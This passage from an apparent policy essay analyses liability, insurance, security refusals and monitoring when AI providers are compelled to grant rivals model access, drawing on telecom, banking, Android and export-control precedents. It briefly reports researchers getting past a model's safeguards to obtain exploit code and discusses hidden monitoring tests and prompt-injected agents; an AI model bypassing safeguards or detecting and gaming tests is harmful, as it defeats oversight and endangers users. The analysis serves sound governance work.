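Under section 56GC of Australia's Competition and Consumer Act, a bank that provides data in good faith and as the Consumer Data Right requires is not liable for providing it. If the recipient then loses the data, the customer can seek damages from the recipient, which must have adequate insurance or a comparable guarantee. A bank that sends the data to the wrong firm has not followed the rules, so ordinary liability still applies.

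Making the recipient liable instead of the bank removes the bank's best excuse for obstructing a competitor. But customers then depend on the recipient's money and insurance, and the bank has no financial reason to do more than the rules require.

Telephone companies have a different kind of protection. For more than a century, the price lists American carriers filed with regulators have limited what customers can recover when service fails, typically to a refund of charges for the lost time. In 1921 the Supreme Court enforced such a limit over a garbled telegram whose sender had chosen not to pay extra to have it repeated back and checked. After a fire at an Illinois Bell exchange in 1988 cut off many businesses near Chicago, the state's Supreme Court held that they could not recover their lost profits.

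The usual justification for limiting a telephone company's liability is that it has to serve everyone at regulated prices. It cannot turn away a stockbroker who might lose millions in an outage, or charge the broker more than a florist. A compelled AI provider could make the same argument about outages, and an access order should let it limit its liability for them to the company receiving access. But a price list or contract binds only the customer, so it would not limit what the victims of an attack could claim.

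### Who could be liable for harm from a model

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI models and cloud services, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects even if they were not negligent. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not a company's losses. It sets no upper limit on liability, and manufacturers cannot exclude their liability by contract. When a case is too technical for the victim to prove in the ordinary way, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

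Businesses and other victims outside the directive must rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

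The United States has no comparable federal statute, so claims depend mostly on state law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with claims over her son's suicide against the chatbot company Character Technologies and against Google, which she alleged had supplied a component. The case later settled, so it decided little, but it suggests that a company supplying a model for another company's product may also have to defend itself in court.

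#### A recipient's customer misuses the model

Suppose a programmer uses OpenAI's model through Cursor to break into a hospital's network, and a patient dies because equipment fails. The programmer is liable, but may be impossible to find or have no money. The hospital could accuse Cursor of ignoring warning signs and OpenAI of weak safeguards. In many American states, the companies would argue that they are not responsible for harm resulting from someone else's unforeseeable crime. That defense weakens as developers publish more reports of hackers using their models.

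Under the directive, the patient's family could claim that the model was defective because it helped with a foreseeable attack. The programmer's crime would not reduce what the manufacturer owed them. But the directive's preamble excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book, and no court has decided whether a model's instructions for breaking into a network are information or the output of a defective product.

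#### A thief breaks into the recipient

The recipient is the obvious defendant if it stored its keys carelessly. The provider might share the blame if its logs showed a sudden change in traffic and nobody acted. If the thief takes Europeans' personal data, the EU's data protection law lets a victim recover the whole loss from any company that was involved in the processing and responsible for the harm. As in Jonas's case, the victim does not have to divide up the blame. The company that pays can then claim the others' shares from them.

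#### The recipient alters the model

Under the directive, a firm that substantially changes a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the changed product. A recipient that holds a model's weights and removes its safeguards should therefore be liable for the result. The original developer could still be liable if the harm came from a fault already in the model.

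Fine-tuning on the provider's servers is harder to classify. A change counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A provider under a court order would argue that it never really consented, and the victim would answer that the provider ran the altered model on its own computers and could have tested it. An access statute should settle this by making the recipient responsible for the effects of its training examples and the provider responsible for the tests and filters it keeps.

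The provider may also have a defence if complying with the law caused the defect. This would help if an order made it switch off a filter, but not if the order only made it supply its ordinary model to one more customer, because then the order would not have caused the defect.

#### The American bills

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change who is liable when AI causes harm. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. A company that uses someone else's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors use their models, as long as the developers publish technical information about those models.

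The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would clearly apply if an AI agent deleted a stranger's files unprompted. It would apply less clearly to a deliberate attack by someone using stolen keys, since the model would be doing what its user wanted. The draft was not law in early December 2026. If Congress passed it together with a duty to supply rivals, a developer could be liable for its models' actions in products it had tried not to serve.

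### A $500 million breach

Suppose a court orders a developer to give a small security company access to a restricted model that finds flaws in software. The company has $10 million in capital and $20 million in insurance. A thief breaks in, uses the model to attack hospitals, and causes $500 million in losses. Assume that the thief is never caught, that the insurance pays in full, and that the company's other creditors receive nothing.

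The following table compares three rules. Under the shared rule, a court finds the provider 20% responsible, and each firm owes only its own share.

| Rule | Provider pays | Recipient pays | Insurer pays | Victims are left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider pays first, then recovers what it can | $470 million | $10 million | $20 million | Nothing |
| Only the recipient is liable | Nothing | $10 million | $20 million | $470 million |
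| Shared, with 20% for the provider | $100 million | $10 million | $20 million | $370 million |

The shared rule leaves the victims without full compensation because the recipient owes $400 million and can pay only $30 million. Some legal systems would let the victims collect the full amount from either firm. The provider would then pay $470 million even though the court found it only 20% responsible.

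The recipient loses $10 million under every rule. Once a breach costs more than $30 million, the recipient pays nothing for further losses, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst breaches. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A rule that relies on the recipient alone therefore protects the public poorly, even if it seems fair to the provider.

#### Whether the provider will connect

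To see how the provider might respond, assume a 0.5% chance of such a breach in a year. Monitoring the recipient closely would cost $500,000 a year and halve the chance. Under the rule that the provider pays first, its expected annual cost without monitoring is:

0.5% × $470 million = $2.35 million

With monitoring, it is:

0.25% × $470 million + $500,000 = $1.675 million

The table gives the same calculation for the other rules. It adds a rule that fully protects the provider if it monitors the recipient and makes the provider pay first if it does not.

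| Rule | Expected annual cost without monitoring | Expected annual cost with monitoring | Does monitoring save the provider money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider pays first | $2.35 million | $1.675 million | Yes |
| Only the recipient is liable | Nothing | $500,000 | No |
| Shared, with 20% for the provider | $500,000 | $750,000 | No |
| Provider protected only if it monitors | $2.35 million | $500,000 | Yes |

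Monitoring is worth its cost to society because it prevents $1.25 million of expected loss for $500,000. But the provider would not buy it voluntarily under either the recipient-only rule or the shared rule.

If the provider earns $2 million a year from the recipient, paying first still leaves it a profit of $325,000 if it monitors. If the chance of a breach is twice as high, the provider loses $850,000 a year even with monitoring. A willing seller would then raise its price or decline. A compelled provider may be unable to do either, so it will look for security reasons to refuse access or let the connection work badly.

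All of these probabilities are assumptions, and nobody has enough experience of such breaches to measure them. The ranking in the table is more reliable than the amounts. The ranking would change if monitoring were much less effective, because then even a provider that had to pay first might not monitor.

### What insurance cannot cover

Requiring the recipient to buy enough insurance to cover the whole $500 million would cost it $2.5 million a year at a 0.5% risk, before the insurer's expenses and profit. That is a quarter of its capital. Such cover may also be unavailable. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers leave generative AI out of general liability policies.

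Payment firms are much easier to insure than firms that receive access to AI models. An insurer that covers millions of small payments can estimate next year's thefts from last year's. Breaches involving AI models may be rare and very large. They may also happen together, because a trick that defeats a model's safeguards at one recipient will probably work at the others on the same day, and the insurer could then face all its claims at once.

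Policies also exclude some of the most likely large attacks. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that severely impair a country's ability to function. A recipient might therefore be insured against attacks by a criminal gang but not by the foreign intelligence service it was most worried about.

Nuclear power offers one way to cover very large losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear plants carry private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. An access statute could create a similar fund for restricted models, with each recipient paying according to the model's risk and how much it uses it. In the example, the loss that nobody covers has an expected cost, with monitoring,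 of:

0.25% × $470 million = $1.175 million a year

Few small companies could pay this contribution. Opponents of access would conclude that it is not worth the risk, and for many commercial products they would be right. But a company that repairs hospital software might create benefits that its customers do not pay for, so the government could pay part of its contribution. When a provider already sells an ordinary model to thousands of customers, one more recipient adds little risk, and the contribution could be small or zero.

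A fund can only pay a victim who can connect the harm to a model. A reactor accident has a known location, but harm from a model can be hard to trace. If a thief uses a restricted model to find a flaw in a router, keeps the explanation and attacks a factory a year later, the factory's owner may see only an ordinary break-in. The provider's logs could contain evidence of the link, but investigators would need a reason to check them. Tracing the harm is even harder when a rival has used distillation to train another model and somebody misuses that one.

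Courts have sometimes compensated victims who could not identify whose product hurt them. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy recover damages from its makers in proportion to their market shares. That worked because the makers had all sold essentially the same drug. AI models differ in ability and safeguards, and the attacker may have used no model at all. The statute could require providers and recipients to keep security logs for several years, which would help trace the source of the harm in some cases. In the others, no liability rule will get the victims compensated, so the access order has to prevent the harm by limiting access.

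### How far to protect a compelled provider

A provider forced to grant access has a better claim to protection from liability than a willing seller. A seller that dislikes a customer's security can refuse, charge more, or require a bank-backed promise of compensation. If it goes ahead anyway, it has accepted the risk for profit. A compelled provider may have warned that the recipient was careless and been overruled. Making it pay the full $470 million would punish it for obeying the order to grant access.

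The main objection to immunity is that it would make the provider careless. In the example, a provider with no liability does save $500,000 by not monitoring. The effect could be worse in practice because the recipient is a rival. A provider that bears none of the loss might even gain if a breach destroyed the recipient, as long as customers did not also blame the provider.

Protection from liability should therefore depend on what the provider does. A statute could include this clause: "The provider is not liable for harm caused through access that this Act requires if it proves that it applied the required safeguards, monitored the recipient's traffic and acted promptly on signs of misuse." As in European payments, the firm that holds the records would have to prove its case. The clause should not cover faults in the model that would have harmed any customer, because the access order did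 not create them.

A provider might do only what the regulator's list requires, and a list written in January could be out of date by June. Requiring the provider to act on signs of misuse would partly solve this, because it could not ignore an attack visible in its own logs. The statute could also make the provider bear a small share of any loss, even if it has complied. In the example, a 5% share would cost it $25 million, more than twelve years' profit from that recipient. At a 0.25% annual risk, the expected cost is only $62,500 a year, which would hardly discourage the provider from connecting.

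The order should follow the payment rules more closely when dividing liability between the firms. The recipient should repay whatever the provider has to pay victims, unless the recipient proves that its own part of the system worked. The recipient should also carry insurance that names the provider as a beneficiary, and lose access if the cover lapses. The monitor should set the amount of cover, because the provider could easily exclude every small competitor by demanding unlimited cover.

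Only a legislature can give the broader protection. A judge who orders access as an antitrust remedy can make the recipient compensate the provider, but cannot take away the right of hospitals or patients to sue, because they are not parties to the case. In the EU, even a national parliament could not take away that right for claims under the Product Liability Directive. In the example, the recipient's promise to compensate the provider is worth at most $30 million, or 6% of the loss. A judge who thinks it unfair to leave the provider with the rest of the loss should order access to a less dangerous version of the model.

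## Judging a refusal made on security grounds

A provider that may have to pay for a recipient's mistakes has a good reason to refuse access to careless recipients. But it can also cite security to refuse a competitor whose security is fine, and the two written refusals will look much the same. American regulators spent more than twenty years on a dispute of this kind, over whether AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network, could forbid customers to attach other companies' equipment to it.

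### Outside equipment on AT&T's network

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the caller. AT&T's tariff, the terms of service it filed with the FCC, banned every attachment that AT&T had not supplied. According to History of Computer Communications, AT&T argued at hearings in 1950 that the cup distorted speech, so anyone who spoke to a Hush-A-Phone user got a worse call than they had paid for. The FCC accepted this argument, but a federal appeals court overruled the agency in 1956, pointing out that callers could lawfully produce the same effect by cupping a hand round the mouthpiece.

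AT&T then loosened the tariff but still banned equipment that linked its network to another system. The ban covered the Carterfone, a cradle that let someone on an ordinary telephone talk to someone on a two-way radio. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, had sold about 3,500 by 1966. AT&T argued that it was responsible for the whole network and therefore had to control every part of it. It also argued that outside manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their equipment obsolete.

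The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected both arguments for lack of evidence. The ban was unreasonable because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones, and discriminatory because AT&T approved its own connecting equipment. AT&T could not excuse itself by saying it had not known the Carterfone was harmless, because it had banned the device without regard to its effects. It could still exclude devices that caused actual harm, set reasonable technical standards and tighten them as the network improved. The Supreme Court of California later read the ruling to require a telephone company to show actual or probable harm, not just possible harm.

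AT&T's new tariffs let customers connect their own equipment, but only through a protective device that AT&T supplied and charged for. Customers also could not provide their own dialling component. Objectors told the FCC that AT&T was again assuming that customers' equipment would cause harm, but the FCC let the tariffs take effect.

The danger AT&T cited was real. In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel identified four ways outside equipment could do harm: dangerous voltages, excessively strong signals, badly balanced lines and faulty dialling signals. In 1974 the FCC took up a dispute over an answering machine, assuming that its four batteries could not harm the network. According to History of Computer Communications, the machine had a design fault and could have harmed the network in some circumstances.

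The National Academy panel thought either protective devices or a certification programme could control these risks. The FCC chose certification in 1975, and it took full effect in 1977, after the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge. Manufacturers tested their equipment against published limits and registered it with the FCC. Most non-voice signals, for example, could not average more than about an eighth of a milliwatt over any three seconds, because stronger ones leak into other people's calls. Registered equipment could plug straight into the network. In 1981 a jury found that AT&T had used the protective device to keep out Litton, a competing equipment maker, and AT&T eventually owed about $277 million.

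The dispute ended once the FCC had a stated harm, a limit that anyone could measure, and a certifier other than AT&T. Such a clear limit will rarely exist for AI models. Cennamo and Meyers also note that security is easier to manage where access is physical and few companies want it.

### JPMorgan's charges for customer data

In 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, told data aggregators that it would charge them for access to customers' account data, which they collect on behalf of apps. Plaid, the largest aggregator, accounted for 57% of this traffic in June and agreed to pay in September, according to Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan's Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025). Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya had also agreed by November, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan secures deals with fintech aggregators over fees to access data* (2025). EMARKETER's *How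 JPMorgan's 'open banking' fees are playing out* reports that the four companies make more than 95% of aggregators' data requests to the bank and that they negotiated lower prices.

JPMorgan had a case, as it received 1.89 billion requests from aggregators in June, or about 730 a second, and called the load "massively taxing", according to American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data*. CNBC reported that customers had started only about 13% of them. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, wanted third parties to pay for access, use the data only as customers had authorised, and be liable for the risks they created.

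The app companies also had a case. The 2024 federal rule prohibited fees, and Banking Dive reported that the companies' trade groups accused large banks of using uncertainty over the rule's future to impose "unlawful tolls". Also, an app that warns customers before they go overdrawn has to check their balances even while they are asleep.

Dimon's three demands need separate answers. If the bank is worried about load on its systems, it could charge for requests or publish a cap that exempts requests customers start themselves. If it is worried about careless storage, it should check how the aggregator stores data. An AI provider that cites security but then offers to drop the objection for a higher price probably objected for commercial reasons.

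The 2024 rule, still blocked in court, sets a useful standard for refusals. A bank may deny access over a specific risk it knows about, such as a third party's poor data security, if it applies its policy consistently. Two New York bills would also ban fees and limit the grounds for refusal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* (2026), but both were still in committee in June.

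### Integrity and trust on phones

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act requires Apple and Google to give other companies free access to the operating-system features their own products use. Apple and Google may take measures to protect the system's integrity only if these are strictly necessary, proportionate and duly justified, according to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025).

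In that decision, the Commission required Apple to open iPhone features to other companies' watches and headphones, and it read the integrity exception narrowly. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission found that legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as separate justifications and rejected them. Apple also could not exclude a company merely because Apple distrusted it, since nobody outside Apple could verify that judgement.

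In April 2026 the Commission proposed to apply Article 6(7) to AI assistants on Google's Android. Apple (2026) objected, although the draft did not bind it. Apple had a stake in the outcome, as it had asked for Article 6(7) to be repealed or completely overhauled. Its strongest point was that the draft relied too much on users' consent, and it cited a survey of 205 people in which 90% gave AI agents more permissions than the agents needed.

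Apple also opposed independent vetting, because the public and regulators hold the maker of an operating system responsible when something goes wrong. It proposed that outside assistants send sensitive requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would check each request, limit the data it released and ask the user to confirm where necessary. This could contain a compromised assistant, but the company running the agent would also control how quickly and how well its competitors' assistants worked.

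The Commission's final decision of July 16 covers 11 Android features, including voice activation and the ability to act inside other apps. For the five most sensitive, Google may admit only assistants that meet objective privacy, security and integrity standards, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Independent bodies can certify assistants alongside Google, and each application must get an answer within four weeks. Google must accept applications from May 2027 and open most of the features by August 2027.

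This answers much of Apple's objection but leaves Google with a lot of control. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Among other conditions, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is far harder to measure than an eighth of a milliwatt. Google may temporarily suspend an assistant if it has a consistent body of evidence of practices that can cause severe and immediate harm, but the decision does not state how strong that evidence must be.

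The decision also gives other companies' assistants equal access to small AI models that run on the phone, including Google's Gemini Nano. No other order described here comes closer to compelled access to an AI model, though these are not frontier models. Because they are not among the five restricted features, Google would have to rely on the general integrity exception to exclude a developer that misused them. Apple's complaint that the draft gave Google no clear way to stop such a developer therefore still has some merit.

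On the same day, the Commission specified how Google must share search data. Chatbots with search functions qualify to receive the data, but Google may first assess whether a particular recipient poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). This adds the check on recipients that Article 6(11) lacks.

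Google objected in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that outside apps would gain powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers now do. By late September, the company was challenging both decisions in court, according to Sood's *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (2026). EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), which is critical of the Commission, proposes limiting deep system access to products certified under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. That would give Google less discretion, but the Act's main duties were not due to apply until December 2027, four months after Google's deadline. A general product certificate might also reveal little about whether an AI assistant obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email.

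### Windows and the CrowdStrike outage

The 2002 American judgment against Microsoft required it to disclose technical information that competing software needed to work with Windows. Microsoft could withhold parts whose disclosure would compromise the security of particular installations of systems such as antivirus or encryption software. The Justice Department described this as a narrow exception for items such as actual keys and authorisation tokens, so Microsoft could not withhold a whole interface just because it related to security. For security-related interfaces, it could require applicants to show a reasonable business need, meet objective standards and have their programs tested by a third party, though Microsoft approved the testers.

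An AI order could use the same distinction. A provider need not reveal the exact rules its filters use to detect attacks, because attackers would use them to avoid detection. It should still have to disclose how a recipient's software connects to the model and what to do when a filter blocks a request.

Microsoft blamed a different access obligation for the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024. A faulty update from the security company crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted flights and hospital appointments, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Blames 2009 EU Agreement For World's Biggest IT Outage*. CrowdStrike's software ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can stop the whole machine. Microsoft's *Windows security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirmed that the error was an attempt to read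 memory outside the permitted area. Microsoft claimed that a 2009 undertaking to the European Commission prevented it from closing the kernel to outsiders, as Apple had done.

In that undertaking, Microsoft (2009) promised that other companies' software could work with its products "on an equal footing" with its own. Two months earlier, it had said the terms would cover certain interfaces that its own security products used. If Microsoft's antivirus program used the kernel, competing programs had to have the same access.

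The undertaking left Microsoft several other ways to protect Windows. It could have moved its own security software out of the kernel and offered everyone the same safer interfaces. It did not have to publish interfaces that created security risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's EU agreement means it will be hard to avoid CrowdStrike-like calamities*. The equal-footing promise did not prevent it from requiring all security companies, itself included, to release updates gradually. CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to all its customers at once. After the outage, the Commission said Microsoft had never raised security concerns with it.

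The Internet Governance Project's *Mandated interoperability & cybersecurity* (2024) is more sympathetic to Microsoft, arguing that the company bypassed its own kernel protection, PatchGuard, to satisfy European regulators and so made the outage possible. The argument has some merit, because equal treatment made the kernel harder to close: Microsoft would have had to rebuild its own products too. But the article dates the decision to 2009, which it places before the launch of Windows Vista. Vista went on sale to consumers in January 2007. Symantec and McAfee had objected to PatchGuard in 2006, and according to Dr. Dobb's, Microsoft was already circulating draft interfaces for security companies then. The undertaking therefore did not start the policy, although it may have made the policy harder to reverse.

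Microsoft's later changes weaken its claim further, because it made them without first getting the undertaking withdrawn. It required companies in its antivirus programme to test their updates and release them gradually, and it added a way to repair crashed computers remotely. In June 2025 it announced a preview of Windows interfaces that let security software run outside the kernel, with CrowdStrike among the companies involved.

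### A test for security refusals

An order could require a provider that refuses or restricts access to satisfy six conditions:

1. It names a specific risk: who could suffer what harm, and how this recipient's access would contribute to it.
2. It supports this with evidence, such as logs, test results or past incidents.
3. It applies the same rule to its own products and comparable customers.
4. It uses the least restrictive measure that would control the risk.
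5. It sets a date on which the restriction ends unless somebody renews it, and tells the recipient what would end it sooner.
6. It submits the dispute to an independent adjudicator who can examine classified or hazardous evidence.

The amount of evidence a provider needs should depend on how bad the harm could be. California's reading of *Carterfone*, which requires probable harm, suits a device that might cause crackling on a telephone line, but it would be reckless for a model that might help somebody shut down hospitals. A 60% chance of $100,000 in damage has an expected cost of $60,000, while a 1% chance of $500 million in damage has an expected cost of $5 million. The provider should therefore show that the probability and size of the harm together justify the restriction. It should also have to explain how it estimated both, because otherwise any provider could justify a refusal by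 imagining a large enough disaster.

The same security rule may require different procedures for different companies. A provider can watch its own engineers more closely than a recipient's, so it may need extra reports from the recipient to get equal assurance. But if the provider's own code editor could not pass the security check that a competing editor has to pass, the check is probably a pretext.

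The sixth condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose the provider's evidence is a working method of breaking into a widely used medical device. Putting it in an ordinary court file would expose it to dozens of people, and a judge could hardly tell whether it worked. The adjudicator should be able to send the method to a government testing institute, which could try the attack on an isolated copy of the device and report whether it succeeded without disclosing the method.

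If the evidence is classified, the recipient may be unable to see the main reason for its exclusion. British courts sometimes handle this with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who examine the secret evidence and challenge it on the excluded party's behalf. The advocate usually cannot discuss the evidence with that party after seeing it, so an innocent explanation may never come up. The order should therefore entitle the recipient to a summary detailed enough to answer, such as one stating that requests from a named office on certain dates matched a known attack. If such a summary is impossible, the adjudicator should favour a temporary restriction over permanent exclusion.

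### Restrictions that nobody announces

A provider can avoid the test by never formally refusing. It can respond slowly to a competitor's requests, set a usage limit just below what the competitor needs, or supply the previous model while its own product uses the new one.

The German software company SAP faces allegations of this kind from Celonis, which sells tools for analysing the business data that SAP holds for its customers. Celonis says that SAP, after buying a competing tool, limited the ways of extracting data, withdrew technical support and priced access to favour its own product. Albertson, Ensign and Ostrau report in *Cracks in the Data Door* that a federal judge let most of the antitrust claims proceed in October 2025. The judge treated the restrictions as limits on customers' access to their own data rather than as a simple refusal to deal with a rival. A company that wants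 better access to an AI model could not easily use that argument, because customers do not own the model.

After the 1996 Telecommunications Act, regulators in several American states compared how quickly incumbent telephone companies filled competitors' orders with how quickly they served their own customers, and made the incumbents pay when the gap grew too large. Verizon paid competitors $10 million for its delays in New York, which were the subject of *Trinko*.

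The monitor of an AI order could make the same comparison by sending identical requests with the recipient's credentials and with those of the provider's own product. It should use raw requests, because two code editors may wrap the same question in different instructions. It could compare:

- the delay before an answer begins, and the speed after that;
- the shares of requests that fail, hit a limit or meet a refusal;
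- the model version, and the date each product received it;
- the share of test tasks the model solves.

The last measure needs a large sample. Suppose that the model solves 70% of 2,000 coding tasks for the provider's product and 66% for the recipient. If each set is a random sample, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 2,000 + 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

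The four-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a hundred tests. With only 200 tasks on each side, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and chance could easily produce a four-point gap.

The monitor also has to hide its tests among ordinary traffic. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A provider that could recognise test requests could similarly treat only those as well as requests from its own product. The monitor should also test at busy times, when a provider short of capacity is most likely to favour its own product.

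A gap can arise without bad faith, because the recipient's servers may be further away or its users may ask about subjects on which the filters are stricter. But the provider holds the records that could explain the gap, so if the monitor finds a significant one, the provider should have to explain it or restore equal service. For new versions, the drafter could copy the Android decision, under which Google must offer outsiders new functions of the listed features as soon as its own services can use them.

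### Cutting off first and reviewing after

Some dangers will not wait for six conditions. If the provider sees a recipient's account being used to attack a power company, it should cut the account off immediately, without asking anyone. The review comes afterwards, on a timetable such as this:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The provider suspends the account or function involved and tells the monitor and the recipient |
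| Within 24 hours | The provider gives the monitor its evidence and the recipient a summary |
| Within 3 days | The monitor ends, narrows or continues the suspension |
| Within 14 days | The adjudicator applies the full test |

The order must also state what happens if the adjudicator misses the deadline. For an ordinary model that thousands of companies already use, access should resume automatically, because the extra risk is small and a start-up may not survive a long wait. For a model with restricted release, access should remain suspended, because a dangerous answer cannot be taken back. The monitor should then have to explain the delay to the court, so the provider gains nothing by dragging out the case.

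Providers will sometimes be wrong to suspend access. If they had to compensate the recipient for every mistake, they would hesitate during real attacks, but if they never had to pay, they could suspend a competitor on the day it launched a product. A sensible rule would make the provider pay the recipient's losses only if it had no reasonable basis for the suspension, kept it going after the danger had passed, or suspended far more than it needed to.

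### Three refusals

#### A cut-off after a rival's takeover bid

Suppose a provider learns that a competing developer has offered to buy one of its customers, as happened with Windsurf, and ends access on security grounds. A bid does not itself create a security risk. In large American deals, the buyer cannot legally take control until the merger review's waiting period ends, so at first the same people run the same systems.

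After the purchase, the buyer's researchers might use the account for distillation or study the provider's unreleased features. The provider would need evidence that this buyer is likely to do either. A record of broken contracts, which OpenAI cited against Musk's companies, is relevant, but a breach of an agreement not to misuse a supplier's technology is much stronger evidence than a dispute over rent.

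Separate accounts, a ban on passing answers to the buyer's researchers, and an audit would be less restrictive than a cut-off. The provider could also keep unreleased features from the customer until the audit is complete. An immediate cut-off would therefore fail the test unless the provider had evidence of actual misuse or the buyer rejected these conditions. The provider may still have a valid commercial or contractual reason to end access, but it should have to defend that reason openly instead of citing security.

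#### A block after suspected distillation

Suppose the provider's software flags a recipient whose accounts have sent 50,000 variations on a few coding prompts. This is a specific risk with some evidence behind it, and an immediate pause is reasonable because the recipient can keep every answer it receives. A flag alone does not justify ending access, however. Assume that 5 of 1,000 customers are distilling, and that the software catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

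distillers flagged: 5 × 90% = 4.5

innocent customers flagged: 995 × 1% ≈ 10

Only about 31% of the flagged customers would be distillers. The recipient might have an innocent reason for sending thousands of similar requests, such as rewriting a bank's old programs in a new programming language.

The provider should pause only the suspicious traffic, so that the recipient's ordinary users keep their service. The recipient could then show the monitor what it did with the model's answers. If the recipient has a good explanation, the provider restores full access. If the monitor finds the answers in a training set, permanent termination passes the test. If the evidence remains unclear, the provider could restore service under a lower limit for 30 days and check whether the pattern returns.

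#### Withholding a model that is good at hacking

Suppose a provider's newest model finds serious flaws in common software and writes programs that exploit them. The maker of a competing code editor demands access, and the provider refuses. The risk is specific, and a testing institute can check the evidence by running the model on software whose flaws the institute already knows.

If the provider does not use the model in its own products, it satisfies the equal-treatment condition. The provider could meet the editor's need with a version that lacks the dangerous abilities. Refusing the full model would then pass the test, provided the refusal is reviewed every 90 days, since the risk may fall as software makers fix the flaws.

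The result changes if the provider sells its own flaw-finding service built on the full model and refuses a qualified security company that wants to compete with it. The provider has accepted that some outsiders may benefit from the model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, so it must show why its own service is safer than the competitor's would be. If its engineers check every result before a customer sees it, for example, it should offer the competitor access on the same condition, with reviewers whom the monitor approves. If it can't show any such difference, a blanket refusal fails the test.

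## Checking the order against export controls and AI safety law

Even if a provider is willing to serve a rival, another law may forbid it. A court could order access that an export-control agency prohibits without a licence. Such prohibitions can be imposed quickly. In June 2026, a single letter from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from every customer.

### The directive of June 2026

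Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to obtain a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

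Under US export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer in Ohio as well as one in Toronto, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The company called the recall disproportionate,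 but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, and the administration did not publicly defend its decision at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026).

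#### Who kept access

About 200 organisations had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, and some of them kept their access. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco both confirmed this. Constantin describes the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as cut off, while Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* reports that ENISA had an invitation but never got access. The second account fits better with Bloomberg Law's June 1 report that ENISA had yet to receive access. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 was not confirmed until September.

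On June 26 Lutnick partly relented. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an approved list, to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained restricted.

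#### What Anthropic promised

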